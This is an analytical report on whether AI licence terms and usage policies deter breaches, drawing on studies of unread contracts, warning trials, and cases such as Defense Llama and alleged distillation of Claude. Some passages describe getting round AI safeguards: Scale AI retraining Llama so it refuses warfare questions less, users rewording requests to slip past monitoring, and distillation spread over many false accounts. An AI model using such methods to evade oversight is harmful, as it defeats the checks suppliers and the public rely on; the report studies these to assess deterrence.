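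Some threats of enforcement have deterred the wrong people. The image company Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would "come find You and collect that money" from users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers who were testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted work complained that the threat discouraged such research, and Midjourney removed it. This is some evidence that a blunt threat of a lawsuit can deter people, at least when they work under their own names and have something to lose.

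### Who would notice

For an open-weight model, the developer's first difficulty is finding out about the breach. McDuff and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1 percent, or roughly 79,000, had RAIL licences, and each may have many users unknown to the developer. More than a million repositories had no licence. People often repost models without their terms, so some of these repositories may contain restricted models whose users do not know about the restrictions.

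Besides better software, McDuff and colleagues suggest public channels for reporting violations, similar to the question-and-answer site Open Source Stack Exchange. These would work best where outsiders can see the forbidden use. A patient can see that a chatbot is giving medical advice, and the victim of a fake image may come across it. An outsider is unlikely to learn that a firm has used a model to help design a weapon unless an employee discloses it. Reporting would therefore raise p for many ordinary commercial breaches, but by much less for the uses that people fear most.

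Suppliers of hosted models can watch for breaches, but for many uses the chance of detection is lower than the 90 percent in the earlier example. A phishing email can look identical to an honest one, so the supplier may see the request and still miss the breach. Henderson and Lemley also report that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice despite terms against using them for professional advice. They found it unclear in 2024 how closely suppliers monitored their users. A user who breaks a rule every day without consequences will learn to ignore it, even if the supplier could enforce it.

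### The policies of November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both issued revised policies that were due to take effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that the company may warn users or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. Banned users may not return through another account, and no one else may give them access. The policy does not mention fines or damages. But Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of a contract, so the company could in principle claim damages for a breach.

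Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access or "experience other penalties", which the company does not specify, and they can appeal. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) contained the same warning, so the revision did not raise the stated penalty, but it spelled out more forbidden conduct. For example, users may not have OpenAI's models score or rank training material for a rival model, even on someone else's behalf. If users think penalties are as unlikely under the new rules as under the old ones, the longer list will deter few of them.

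Both companies also report child sexual abuse material, OpenAI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Anthropic to "relevant authorities". Offenders could go to prison under criminal law, and the supplier's monitoring makes that more likely. Few other breaches of either policy lead so directly to the police.

The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), notes that a company running a customer-facing chatbot on Anthropic's model Claude could be in breach because of what its customers do. It advises such companies to check that their own terms cover this conduct. These companies have a reason to police users whom Anthropic may be unable to identify, so the threat of a penalty against a company could also restrain some of its users.

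A business can also lose money without anyone suing it for breach. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect customers who build on its models if a third party claims that the outputs infringe intellectual property. The promise has exceptions, some of which depend on what the customer or its users knew or should have known. A customer that falls within an exception would have to bear the cost of the claim. This penalty matters only when a third party complains, but unlike a lawsuit by OpenAI, it does not depend on OpenAI choosing to act.

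### What this does to p and S

For open-weight models, the legal doubts lower both p and S. The company in the earlier example put its chance of punishment at 5 percent, assuming even odds that the developer would act and even odds that the action would succeed. It stood to gain $200,000 and lose $20 million. These further calculations also use invented figures, except for the $445,000 in the NSO case.

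| What the company's lawyers now believe | p | S | p × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Developer has a 10% chance of success | 1% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Developer also has only a 10% chance of acting | 0.2% | $20 million | $40,000 |
| Original p, but damages like WhatsApp's actual losses | 5% | $445,000 | $22,250 |

Doubts about the developer's legal claim are enough for the company to expect to break even by violating the terms. If its lawyers also conclude that developers rarely sue, or that a court would award only modest damages, the threat of a judgment is too small to outweigh the gain.

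But the company could lose money even if it won in court. Henderson and Lemley expect that any case would be long and hard-fought. The original figures put the chance that the developer sues at 10 percent, so $1 million in legal fees would add $100,000 to the expected cost. If the company thinks developers are as reluctant to sue as in the third row, this falls to $20,000. Exposure is the larger cost, since the earlier example put the expected loss of business at $400,000. That is still twice the gain, and it does not depend on whether anyone owns the weights. A cautious company might therefore obey a restriction that its lawyers consider unenforceable, mainly to avoid exposure.

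None of this helps deter anonymous downloaders, who would face almost no chance of a penalty even if the terms were clearly enforceable, or defendants who could not pay a judgment.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures forbid harmful uses directly than have developers do it by contract. A statute can also give a licence some of the legal force it lacks. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to ensure their systems can mark AI-generated content, and to require licensees by contract to preserve this capability. If a company learns that a licensee has removed it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute imposes that duty, it should not depend on whether the weights are protected by copyright. The company still has to discover the breach, and the act covers only this one obligation.

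The legal doubts matter much less for hosted models, because a supplier can refuse to serve someone whether or not it owns a copyright. So p depends mainly on how well the supplier monitors use and how consistently it acts on violations. S depends on how much the user would lose if banned. If a firm would need $500,000 to rebuild its product on another supplier's model, a 50 percent chance of a ban carries an expected penalty of $250,000, which outweighs the $200,000 gain. If rival models are so similar that switching costs only $50,000, the expected penalty is $25,000 and the firm breaks the terms. Competition between suppliers therefore weakens the threat against businesses. For individuals, Anthropic's rule against returning after a ban will raise S only if the company can recognise someone who comes back.

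## Careless users who never read the terms

A threat can deter only people who know about it. Someone who has never heard of a use restriction expects no penalty for breaking it, so p is zero and S makes no difference, however large it is. Many people who break an AI developer's terms are probably in this position. They clicked "accept" without reading, and later used the model for something they didn't know was forbidden.

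### How few people read

Researchers have measured whether users read terms most directly for ordinary software. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records from 45,091 US households that had agreed to let a research company log every page they visited. The records covered their visits in January 2007 to the websites of 66 software companies, all of which posted their licences where shoppers could read them before buying.

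People opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about one visit in 2,200. Many visitors may only have wanted a manual or an update, so Bakos and colleagues also looked at the 3,534 shoppers who started to pay. Six of them, or 0.17 percent, had opened the licence. Across all visits to these companies, people who opened a licence typically spent 29 seconds on it, though the average licence would take eight to ten minutes to read. The researchers expanded the sample to 90 companies for the version they published in 2014, and again found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence.

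*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people read terms they must accept before joining a service. The researchers asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Nobody could skip the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read, but half the students spent 14 seconds or less on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take their first-born child as payment. Some 93 percent of the students agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses.

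The same researchers repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022). This time the terms required participants to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83 percent accepted. Some may have noticed the clause and not cared, since they thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. But participants spent an average of 81 seconds on a document that takes at least 16 minutes to read, so few can have read much of it.

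Asking users whether they read the terms would not reveal many of those who don't. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a survey in which 65 percent of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. In their own experiment, 78 percent of people in that age group accepted the policy without opening it.

Shorter terms might help a little. In an experiment by Steinfeld, described in the same paper, almost 80 percent of the people given a checkbox and a link to a policy ticked the box without following the link. Others saw the policy itself, which was only 451 words long, and spent close to a minute on it, enough to read about half. However, Obar (2016) argued in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner that length and complexity are only part of the problem. People go online to do something else, and most of the students praised the quick way to join because it let them skip the policies.

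A company's reputation may also discourage users from reading its terms. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open licences from small companies and from companies that gave their software away, perhaps because they trusted the established ones. If AI users behave similarly, they will be least likely to read the terms of the best-known developers.

Not knowing the terms matters more when a restriction is hard to guess. Anyone can guess that a policy forbids fraud, and a would-be fraudster who hasn't read it may still fear the police. But people may well not guess that a licence forbids giving medical advice or, as in one of Contractor and colleagues' sample clauses, using a weather model outside the northeastern United States. These are also the rules a well-meaning person is most likely to break.

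### Warnings on decoy websites

If people don't read rules in advance, a supplier could show them the relevant rule when they are about to break it. The best evidence that this can work comes from two Australian trials of warnings meant to stop people from viewing sexual material involving children. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested the warnings on fake websites that claimed to offer other kinds of pornography.

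For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues built a working bodybuilding website and advertised it on social media to men aged 18 to 30. The website carried a fake advert for a site with "barely legal" pornography. The 419 people who clicked on the advert did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned them either to go straight to the fake site's entrance page or to see one of four full-screen warnings first.

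One of the warnings read, "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest." According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, 48 percent of the 99 people who saw this message then tried to enter the site, compared with 73 percent of the 100 who saw no message. With groups this small, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 12 and 38 percentage points, but is very unlikely to be zero.

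*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) reports a similar trial with 528 men. The fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the men who saw no warning, 60 percent tried to enter. This fell to 43 percent among those who read a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and to 38 percent among those who also saw a short animation of a man uploading an image and getting arrested. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

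These are large effects for a sentence or two of text, especially since neither threat was very precise. The first referred only to "some countries", and the second concerned images of people who look under 18, although the site's request was for images of women.

But many people ignored the warnings. The researchers recorded little more than internet addresses, so they couldn't tell whether the men who turned back gave up or found a similar site. Neither trial included a full-screen interruption without a warning, so some people may have turned back because they had a moment to think rather than because they feared arrest.

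### Warnings to intruders

Warnings have had much less effect on people who break into computers. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments with computers set up at an American university for hackers to attack. Once an intruder had guessed a password, some of the computers displayed a banner warning that the university monitored the system, that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties, and that the university might pass evidence to the police. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in the other.

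The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. According to *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary by START, a research consortium that helped fund the work, the banner raised the probability that an intruder would leave sooner by more than 20 percent. Maimon told START that the result should apply to most computers but not to those of governments and banks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

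Later experiments found even weaker effects. Wilson and colleagues tested a shorter banner on 660 computers, and START's *Surveillance banners reduce severity, not number, of hacking incidents* reports about 4.5 intrusions per computer with or without it. Intruders who stayed for more than 50 seconds were 8 percent less likely to enter any commands if they had seen the banner. Testa and colleagues found no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions rates the banners as ineffective but the warnings on the decoy websites as effective.

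Part of the difference may be that hackers often use software that tries passwords automatically, which a banner cannot deter. But the human intruders had also shown that they were willing to commit a crime and put some effort into it, whereas the men in the Australian trials had clicked on an advert while looking at a bodybuilding website.

Maimon and colleagues observed what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders still commit the crime but limit it to reduce the risk of getting caught. This is some help with hacking, because an intruder who leaves after five minutes can do less damage than one who stays for ten. It could be less welcome with AI, because a user who learns that the supplier monitors requests might reword the same request to sound more innocent, which would make the breach harder to detect.

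### Police adverts for would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booter services sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, and many of their customers are teenagers and gamers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts aimed at young men in the UK. The adverts appeared when these men searched for a booter service, and warned that such attacks are illegal.

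*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of measurements to estimate how police action affected the number of attacks. It found that attacks had been rising but levelled off when the adverts appeared, so the adverts seem to have stopped the growth but did not reduce the number of attacks.

That compares well with some much harsher measures. According to a summary of the research by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and prison sentences had no widespread effect. The FBI's takedown of booter websites at the end of 2018 suppressed the market for months, but it did so by removing the service rather than by frightening customers.

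The adverts may have worked because they made people think about the police while they were still deciding whether to buy. Krebs on Security (2020), a news site on computer crime, quotes an NCA report in which offenders said they had not considered law enforcement until someone they knew or had heard of was arrested. An advert in the search results reaches people before that happens.

This evidence is weaker than that from the Australian trials. Nobody randomly chose who would see the adverts, and police were also arresting people and closing websites during the years Collier and colleagues studied. Police forces elsewhere in Europe have since run similar campaigns, although Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) noted in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that little research supported them.

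Threats may not be the best message. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon compared several adverts from a Dutch police campaign and found that social messages attracted significantly more engagement than the others, including traditional deterrent messages. But people who responded to an advert did not necessarily give up the attack.

### Why this matters for marginal users

The Australian trials let us estimate how many people a warning can deter. If 73 percent of people enter without a warning and 48 percent enter with one, then about 27 percent turn back anyway, 25 percent turn back because of the warning, and 48 percent go ahead despite it. This assumes that the warning doesn't encourage anyone to enter.

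| Warning | Would have turned back anyway | Turned back because of the warning | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible arrest for viewing | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| Sharing certain images is a crime | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| The same, with an animation | 40% | 22% | 38% |

The columns resemble Pogarsky's conformist, deterrable and incorrigible groups, though the people in the last column ignored only one mild warning.

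The people in the middle column are marginal users. They wanted something enough to click on an advert for it, but not enough to click again after a warning, so their B in the test was small. Suppose someone would gain $10 from a forbidden use of a hosted model and has an account worth $300 to them. If they don't know the rule, they go ahead. If after a reminder they expect a 5 percent chance of losing the account, the expected penalty is $15 and they stop. Someone who stands to gain $500 would ignore the same reminder, much as most of the hackers ignored the banner.

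Careless users and marginal users overlap but are not the same group. Someone who builds a medical chatbot without knowing that the licence forbids it may stand to earn a lot from it. A reminder would make them aware of the rule, but whether they then stopped would depend on the penalty they expected or on how they felt about breaking rules. Another person might know the rule and break it because nothing reminded them of it.

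A warning can therefore change behaviour in several ways besides deterrence as defined here. It can tell people about a rule they are happy to follow, embarrass them, or simply interrupt them. A supplier that wants fewer breaches may not care how the warning worked. But if users learned that the supplier never punished anyone, the effect of fear would probably fade, as it did after the drunk-driving crackdown that Ross studied, while the effects of information or embarrassment would survive.

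### How far the results carry over to AI

None of these experiments took place inside an AI product. They did not test reminders of an acceptable use policy or click-to-accept gates for a model, so we can't use them to estimate the effect of either.

The effect of AI suppliers' warnings will probably be smaller. Nearly all the warnings studied invoked criminal law, and a government regulator endorsed the one in the second Australian trial. An AI supplier can usually threaten only to close an account. The Australian trials also concerned sexual behaviour that most men would not want to explain to the police or their families, and few people would feel the same shame about asking a chatbot to draft a legal letter.

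Repetition could weaken the effect further. The men on the decoy websites were probably seeing the warning for the first time, but someone who uses a hosted model every day might see the same reminder hundreds of times and stop noticing it. A supplier could limit this by showing reminders only when a request seems close to a forbidden use, but it would have to recognise such requests.

A hosted supplier, however, can make its threat more believable than the threats in these trials, because it can see the request, tell the user which rule it appears to break, and close the account the same day if the user persists. Since the certainty of a penalty generally matters more than its severity, a small but immediate penalty might deter a marginal user about as well as a remote chance of arrest.

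A supplier could test this quite cheaply by showing a reminder to a random half of the users whose requests seem borderline and counting how many in each half go ahead. It would also need to check whether those who stopped had given up or had reworded the request later. The supplier would probably never find out about users who moved to another supplier's model.

### A clause in a file and a rule on the screen

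Even a very weak reminder could stop more careless users than a clause in a licence. Suppose 1,000 people are each about to do something that a model's terms forbid, and that they read terms about as often as the software shoppers did. One or two of them will have opened the licence, so the clause can stop at most two people, even if everyone who opens the licence reads it all and obeys it. The least effective warning in the Australian trials stopped 17 people in every 100. A reminder in an AI product with a tenth of that effect would stop 17 of the 1,000.

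The comparison is rough because some people learn the rules from news reports or from a model's refusal, without reading the terms. But the clause could match the reminder only if the reminder were about one-hundredth as effective as the least effective Australian warning.

A reminder works best if it is short, so a supplier has to choose which rules to show. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers in consumer contracts generally could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they disclosed it in a standard warning box. The box would have to leave out terms that meet or exceed consumers' expectations. An AI supplier that followed the same principle would show people setting up a medical chatbot a rule such as the one against giving medical advice, and would leave out the rule against fraud, which they would already expect.

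An unread clause still gives the supplier something to point to. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) studied people whom a seller had deceived about a contract. They found that clauses people had not read when they signed had a significant psychological effect once they discovered them. Users who ignored the terms at sign-up might similarly take them seriously when the supplier quotes them in a warning, although their situation differs because they have broken a rule rather than been deceived.

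Suppliers of hosted models control the interface and can show users a rule whenever it becomes relevant. The developer of an open-weight model can show its rules only on the download page, and the forbidden use may come months later. After the download, only the companies that build products on the model can show users the restrictions. Licences such as Open RAIL-M require those companies to include the restrictions in their own terms, where hardly any of their users will see them. A developer that wanted to reach careless users could also require the companies to display the main restrictions in the product.

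## Companies and universities

Few ordinary users read terms, but many companies pay someone to read them, which is why Contractor and colleagues expect organisations to monitor their own compliance. The best-known story supporting this idea is about a software licence from 2002.

### A licence against evil

The programmer Douglas Crockford named and published JSON, a simple format that programs use to exchange data. He put sample code on his website under a common licence that lets people do almost anything with it, but added a requirement that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil" (*The JSON License*, 2002).

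Crockford (2011) said in a talk, *The JSON Saga*, that about once a year a lawyer at IBM, a different one each time, wrote to ask for an exception. IBM wanted to use something he had written in one of its products. It was fairly sure that it would not use the software for evil, but it couldn't say the same of its customers. Crockford's latest reply gave "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint, his tool for checking JavaScript code, for evil, and the lawyer thanked him.

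This supports part of the claim. A lawyer at IBM, one of the world's largest technology companies, asked for permission because of one vague sentence written by a programmer who was very unlikely to sue. IBM's own review found the clause, so Crockford did not have to detect anything.

But IBM does not seem to have given anything up. It asked permission to do what it already planned, and it only had to write a letter to get the exception. In the p × S test, B was whatever IBM would have saved by not writing, perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time, so even a very small risk of trouble was worth avoiding.

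The licence did keep some other people away. Crockford also heard from people who refused to use his software until he changed the licence, and from people who worried that somebody else might regard their use as evil. The licence probably stopped scrupulous people rather than the evildoers he joked about stopping, since a person with bad intentions had no reason to consult him.

Crockford is the only source for all this, and he was telling the story for laughs. He also heard only from people who wrote to him, so he would not have known about a company whose lawyers quietly banned his code or whose engineers never read the licence. Other developers asked him to drop the line, but he kept it for years and did not put the Java version of the code into the public domain until 2022.

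### Defence contractors and Llama

A ban on military use is a harder test than a ban on evil, because some companies clearly wanted to use Meta's Llama models for military work, which the acceptable use policy forbade. On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and companies supporting their work. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), by Meta's then president of global affairs, announced the change and named 14 partners, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, as well as IBM, Microsoft and Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. NDTV reported that Meta was extending the offer to similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban still applied to everyone else.

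Scale AI apparently didn't wait for Meta to announce the exception publicly, as a contractor that policed itself should have. On the day of the announcement, DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale had spent the past year adapting Llama 3 into a model for combat planning and intelligence work. Dan Tadross, a Scale executive, told the site that some users in combatant commands and other military groups could already use it on certain networks. Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so "the past year" is loose, but Scale could hardly have adapted the model and installed it on classified networks in a day.

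The Intercept (2024) gives a different order of events, in which Scale used Llama for the product after the policy changed. That may describe only the public launch. DefenseScoop's account is more detailed and draws on an interview with a Scale executive, so it is probably more reliable about when the work began.

Scale may have had Meta's private consent, which would make its conduct much like IBM's. Meta was one of Scale's investors, and a developer can waive its own terms, as Crockford did. Meta declined to comment for The Intercept's article. If Scale did not have consent, it broke the terms of one of the richest companies in the world, and Meta responded by naming it as a partner. Other companies could then reasonably conclude that a breach carries little risk if the developer might later approve of it.

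The evidence on other contractors is more ambiguous. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on the same day that its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, an internal tool that more than 40,000 employees were already using. Some of them may have used the tool before it included Llama. Lockheed also described fairly ordinary tasks, such as generating code and analysing data, and a lawyer could argue that office software does not become a military application just because an arms maker runs it. Clegg's example of Oracle using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents for technicians is similarly hard to classify.

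Defense Llama is a clearer case. In a demonstration that DefenseScoop attended, it generated a response about how to choose a munition that would destroy a hardened structure near a civilian building. Another company's model refused to answer. Tadross said that commercial models still refused questions about warfare on secure military networks, so Scale trained Llama on military doctrine, the laws of war, and examples of desired answers to make refusals rarer. Meta's safety training therefore did not stop a company with the skill to undo it.

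The best evidence that Meta's ban on defence use of Llama mattered is that Meta lifted it. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) describes the change as Meta granting approval. Contractors had good reason to want that approval in public, because a company that sells software to a government has to advertise it and sign contracts for it. Scale could experiment with Llama in private, but it would have struggled to market a product called Defense Llama under a licence that forbade defence work. Chinese researchers also built a military chatbot on Llama 2, according to GZERO Media, but they had no American buyers to reassure.

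A use restriction may deter a company more from selling a product for a forbidden use than from experimenting with that use. It also gives the developer some influence over the terms if the use goes ahead. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as available only in controlled US government environments, although Scale's military customers would probably have insisted on this limit anyway.

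### Terms that disappear along the way

IBM and the defence contractors are among the most heavily lawyered companies in the world, but public code shows what a wider range of people do with restricted models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models from Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model rather than only mentioning it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects.

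Licences written for AI models often restrict use, and they commonly require anyone who builds on the model to pass the terms on. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether each project's licence was compatible with the licence of the model it used, and found a conflict in 35.5 percent of links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424). In 85 percent of the conflicts, the model had an AI licence and the project had a permissive one, which lets people do almost anything.

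The next table shows how often a project kept the same kind of licence as its model. The last column shows how common that kind was among all project licences the audit found.

| Model's licence | Projects that kept this kind of licence | Share of all project licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (a weaker copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
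| AI licence | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Hardly anyone puts an AI licence on ordinary code, so the 0.4 percent figure was likely to be low whatever developers thought of the terms. Jewitt and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a collapse of compliance. Copyleft does better partly because many programmers choose it for their own work. Even so, it appears four times as often as usual in projects that use copyleft models, perhaps because programmers have had decades to learn what it requires, or because people who like copyleft seek out copyleft models.

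The 35.5 percent figure probably overstates the rate of breaches too. A typical project contains only the model's name and an instruction to download it from Hugging Face, so the project's author may never have distributed the model. Whoever runs the program gets the model from Hugging Face, which displays its licence. Whether the author still had to repeat the terms depends on the licence. Jewitt and colleagues also checked the same links against two sets of rules designed for conventional software. The European Commission's rules flagged 3.2 percent of the links, and rules from an earlier study flagged 1.1 percent. Neither set covers the duties specific to AI licences, so both miss real breaches, but the gap shows how much the 35.5 percent depends on how a single duty is interpreted.

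More importantly, the audit counted licence conflicts, not forbidden uses. If someone builds a recipe finder on Llama and publishes the code under a permissive licence, that counts as a conflict, even though nobody has used the model for anything its developer objects to. The harm comes later, when another company copies the code, sees the permissive licence and never learns of Llama's restrictions.

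Jewitt and colleagues did not ask these developers whether they were unaware of the rules or ignored them, but suggest convenience, limited awareness of licences and the platforms' default settings as explanations. Their prototype for repairing conflicts could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts. In those cases, the developers could have complied by changing a label or adding a file. They gained almost nothing by not doing so, which points to ignorance or neglect.

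In the other 13.6 percent of conflicts, about 5 percent of all the links, the tool had no compatible licence to suggest. Complying might have meant giving up the model, so the developer had something to gain from breaking the terms. Defiance is most likely in these cases, though many of these developers surely hadn't read the licence either.

GitHub hosts students and hobbyists alongside companies, and the audit does not separate them, so it can't refute a claim about organisations that put software through legal review. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) comes closer, because it reports separately on 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face. It examined 462 of their models and datasets that carried permissive licences. These licences require very little, mainly that anyone who passes on the work includes the licence and the copyright notice. Only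 seven of the 462 included both, and none of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did.

Some of these may not be breaches, since an organisation does not need a licence for its own work. But they do show that legal review does not reach everything these organisations release. Google and Meta have very large legal departments, and including two short notices takes almost no effort, yet nobody made sure it was done. Lawyers will probably look closely at a major product or a defence contract, but an engineer uploading a model may not consult them. If use restrictions rely on legal review, they will work unevenly even within a single company.

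### Research on withdrawn data

University researchers, unlike companies, publish what they do, which should make restrictions easier to enforce against them. Contractor and colleagues note that leading computer science conferences such as NeurIPS and CVPR expect researchers to submit their code, and papers normally name the data behind their results. Anyone can therefore look for forbidden uses by reading the papers.

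In 2021 Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what had become of several controversial datasets, including DukeMTMC (surveillance video from Duke University's campus) and MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of faces that Microsoft gathered from the web). The creators had withdrawn both after people raised concerns. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which summarises press coverage of research on these datasets, describes copies that continued to circulate and hundreds of papers built on such data.

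"Hundreds" is not a rate, because it leaves out any researchers who showed restraint by dropping the datasets when their creators withdrew them. A withdrawal is also a weaker signal than a contract term, since a doctoral student who gets a copy from a colleague may never learn that the original was withdrawn.

Even so, the papers show that detection alone achieves little. The use was almost certain to be detected, because the authors announced it themselves, but a penalty was very unlikely. They also had a professional reason to continue, since a new method is easier to judge if it runs on the same data as earlier ones.

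Conferences could change this more easily than the datasets' creators could. Academics would have a strong reason to check whether a dataset had been withdrawn if they expected reviewers to reject any paper that used it. The 2022 report also discusses independent organisations that would look after a dataset throughout its life, but warns that they would struggle to find funding and that academia gives little credit for such work.

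Researchers respond to some threats, such as Midjourney's. But Midjourney addressed its warning to users and stated what they could lose, while a notice that a dataset is no longer available is not addressed to users and does not state any loss.

### Companies accused of copying Claude

Anthropic claims to have found several companies that secretly did what they knew its terms forbade. No company in the cases so far certainly did this. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It later accused Alibaba of similar conduct, involving 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026.

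Anthropic, which makes these claims, sells a rival product and itself holds the records of who used its service. An outsider would want to know how it linked thousands of accounts under false names to one company, and how it told distillation apart from employees using Claude for ordinary work.

If the allegation against Alibaba is right, the average account sent about 1,150 requests over three months. That is fewer than 13 a day, which an office worker could easily send. Distillation can be spread across thousands of accounts without any one of them looking unusual, so the supplier has to notice what the accounts have in common.

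Closing the accounts would also be a small penalty for a company trying to catch up with the leading models. If a new account cost $20, as in the earlier example, losing all 25,000 would cost $500,000, or less than two cents per exchange.

A lawsuit could threaten a larger loss, but it may not be large enough to deter a company. If distillation saves a company $50 million in research and its expected penalty is $1 million, the same as for the company in the first table, the penalty is a fiftieth of the gain. Henderson and Lemley also consider terms against training competing models the most vulnerable to pre-emption, though a supplier may have a stronger claim over lies told to open an account than over the breach of its terms. A Chinese company may doubt that an American judgment would ever cost it anything at home. Even a successful lawsuit can be slow, as WhatsApp took six years to win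 against NSO Group.

If Anthropic is right that these companies used false accounts, that would be fairly good evidence that they were not merely careless, since a company that hasn't read the rules has no reason to hide its identity. But the companies may have been trying to get around a different rule. Anthropic restricts where people may use its products, so a Chinese company might need a false account to use Claude for any purpose.

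Concealment also suggests that the threat had some effect. Like the intruders who saw Maimon's warning banner, a company that spreads its requests over thousands of accounts responds to the risk of detection without giving up its goal. This makes distillation slower and more expensive, and the supplier's job harder.

Publicity did not clearly deter companies. Anthropic publicly accused three companies in February, and it says Alibaba's activity began in April, so the accusation against its rivals did not deter Alibaba. We can't tell whether other companies stopped, or never started, because they did not want to be named next.

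A supplier might deter such companies more effectively by giving them legitimate access that they could lose. OpenAI and Google have sold to subsidiaries of Chinese-owned companies. The supplier can identify a subsidiary that holds a legitimate account, has a contract with it, and can disrupt its business with a ban if it relies on that account. The subsidiary could also misuse the account, so a supplier that takes this approach is assuming that monitoring a known customer is easier than detecting an unknown one.

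### What predicts compliance

The cases differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but it helps to set them side by side.

| Actor | Gain from breaking the terms | Who could notice | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | The time it takes to write a letter | Its own lawyers | Asked for an exception |
| Scale AI | A product to sell to the military | Meta, government buyers | Started work before the public exception, perhaps with private consent |
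| Authors of GitHub projects | Almost nothing | Anyone who looked | Often dropped the model's terms |
| Researchers using withdrawn data | Results they could compare with earlier work | Every reader | Published hundreds of papers |
| Companies that Anthropic accuses | Possibly a large saving in research | Anthropic | Used false accounts, according to Anthropic |

The size of the gain alone does not explain the pattern. IBM and the GitHub authors both had almost nothing to gain from a breach, but IBM asked permission while many of the GitHub authors dropped the terms. The most likely explanation is that someone at IBM was responsible for reading the licence. When little is at stake, legal review probably matters more than the penalty, because even a very small threat is enough to deter once someone has noticed it.

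When the gain is large, noticing the term is not enough to deter a company. A company with lawyers then has a reason to seek an exception, reinterpret the rule or work quietly until it has permission. Scale AI may have done any of these, but it could not easily hide the finished product. That visibility is probably the strongest leverage a developer has over a respectable company. But customers cannot see a forbidden use that stays inside the company, such as using a model to rank job applicants.

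A company should also be more careful if a court can reach its assets. Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba, if true, suggest that this deterrent has limits. Alibaba is a multinational with investors and customers outside China, so it has more to lose abroad than a start-up that operates only at home. Perhaps Alibaba thought that nobody would identify it, or that no customer would leave over a breach of a competitor's terms. Customers might well react differently to a breach that harmed them.

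Auditors and insurers could extend legal review to companies that have little of it. A start-up might ignore licences for years until a buyer's lawyers ask for a list of every model in its product. If founders expect that question, they have a reason to keep to the terms from the start, even though the models' developers will never find them. A scanner like the one Jewitt and colleagues built would make such a list easy to produce. The list would show which models a company uses but not what it uses them for, so it would reveal dropped licence terms far more often than forbidden uses.

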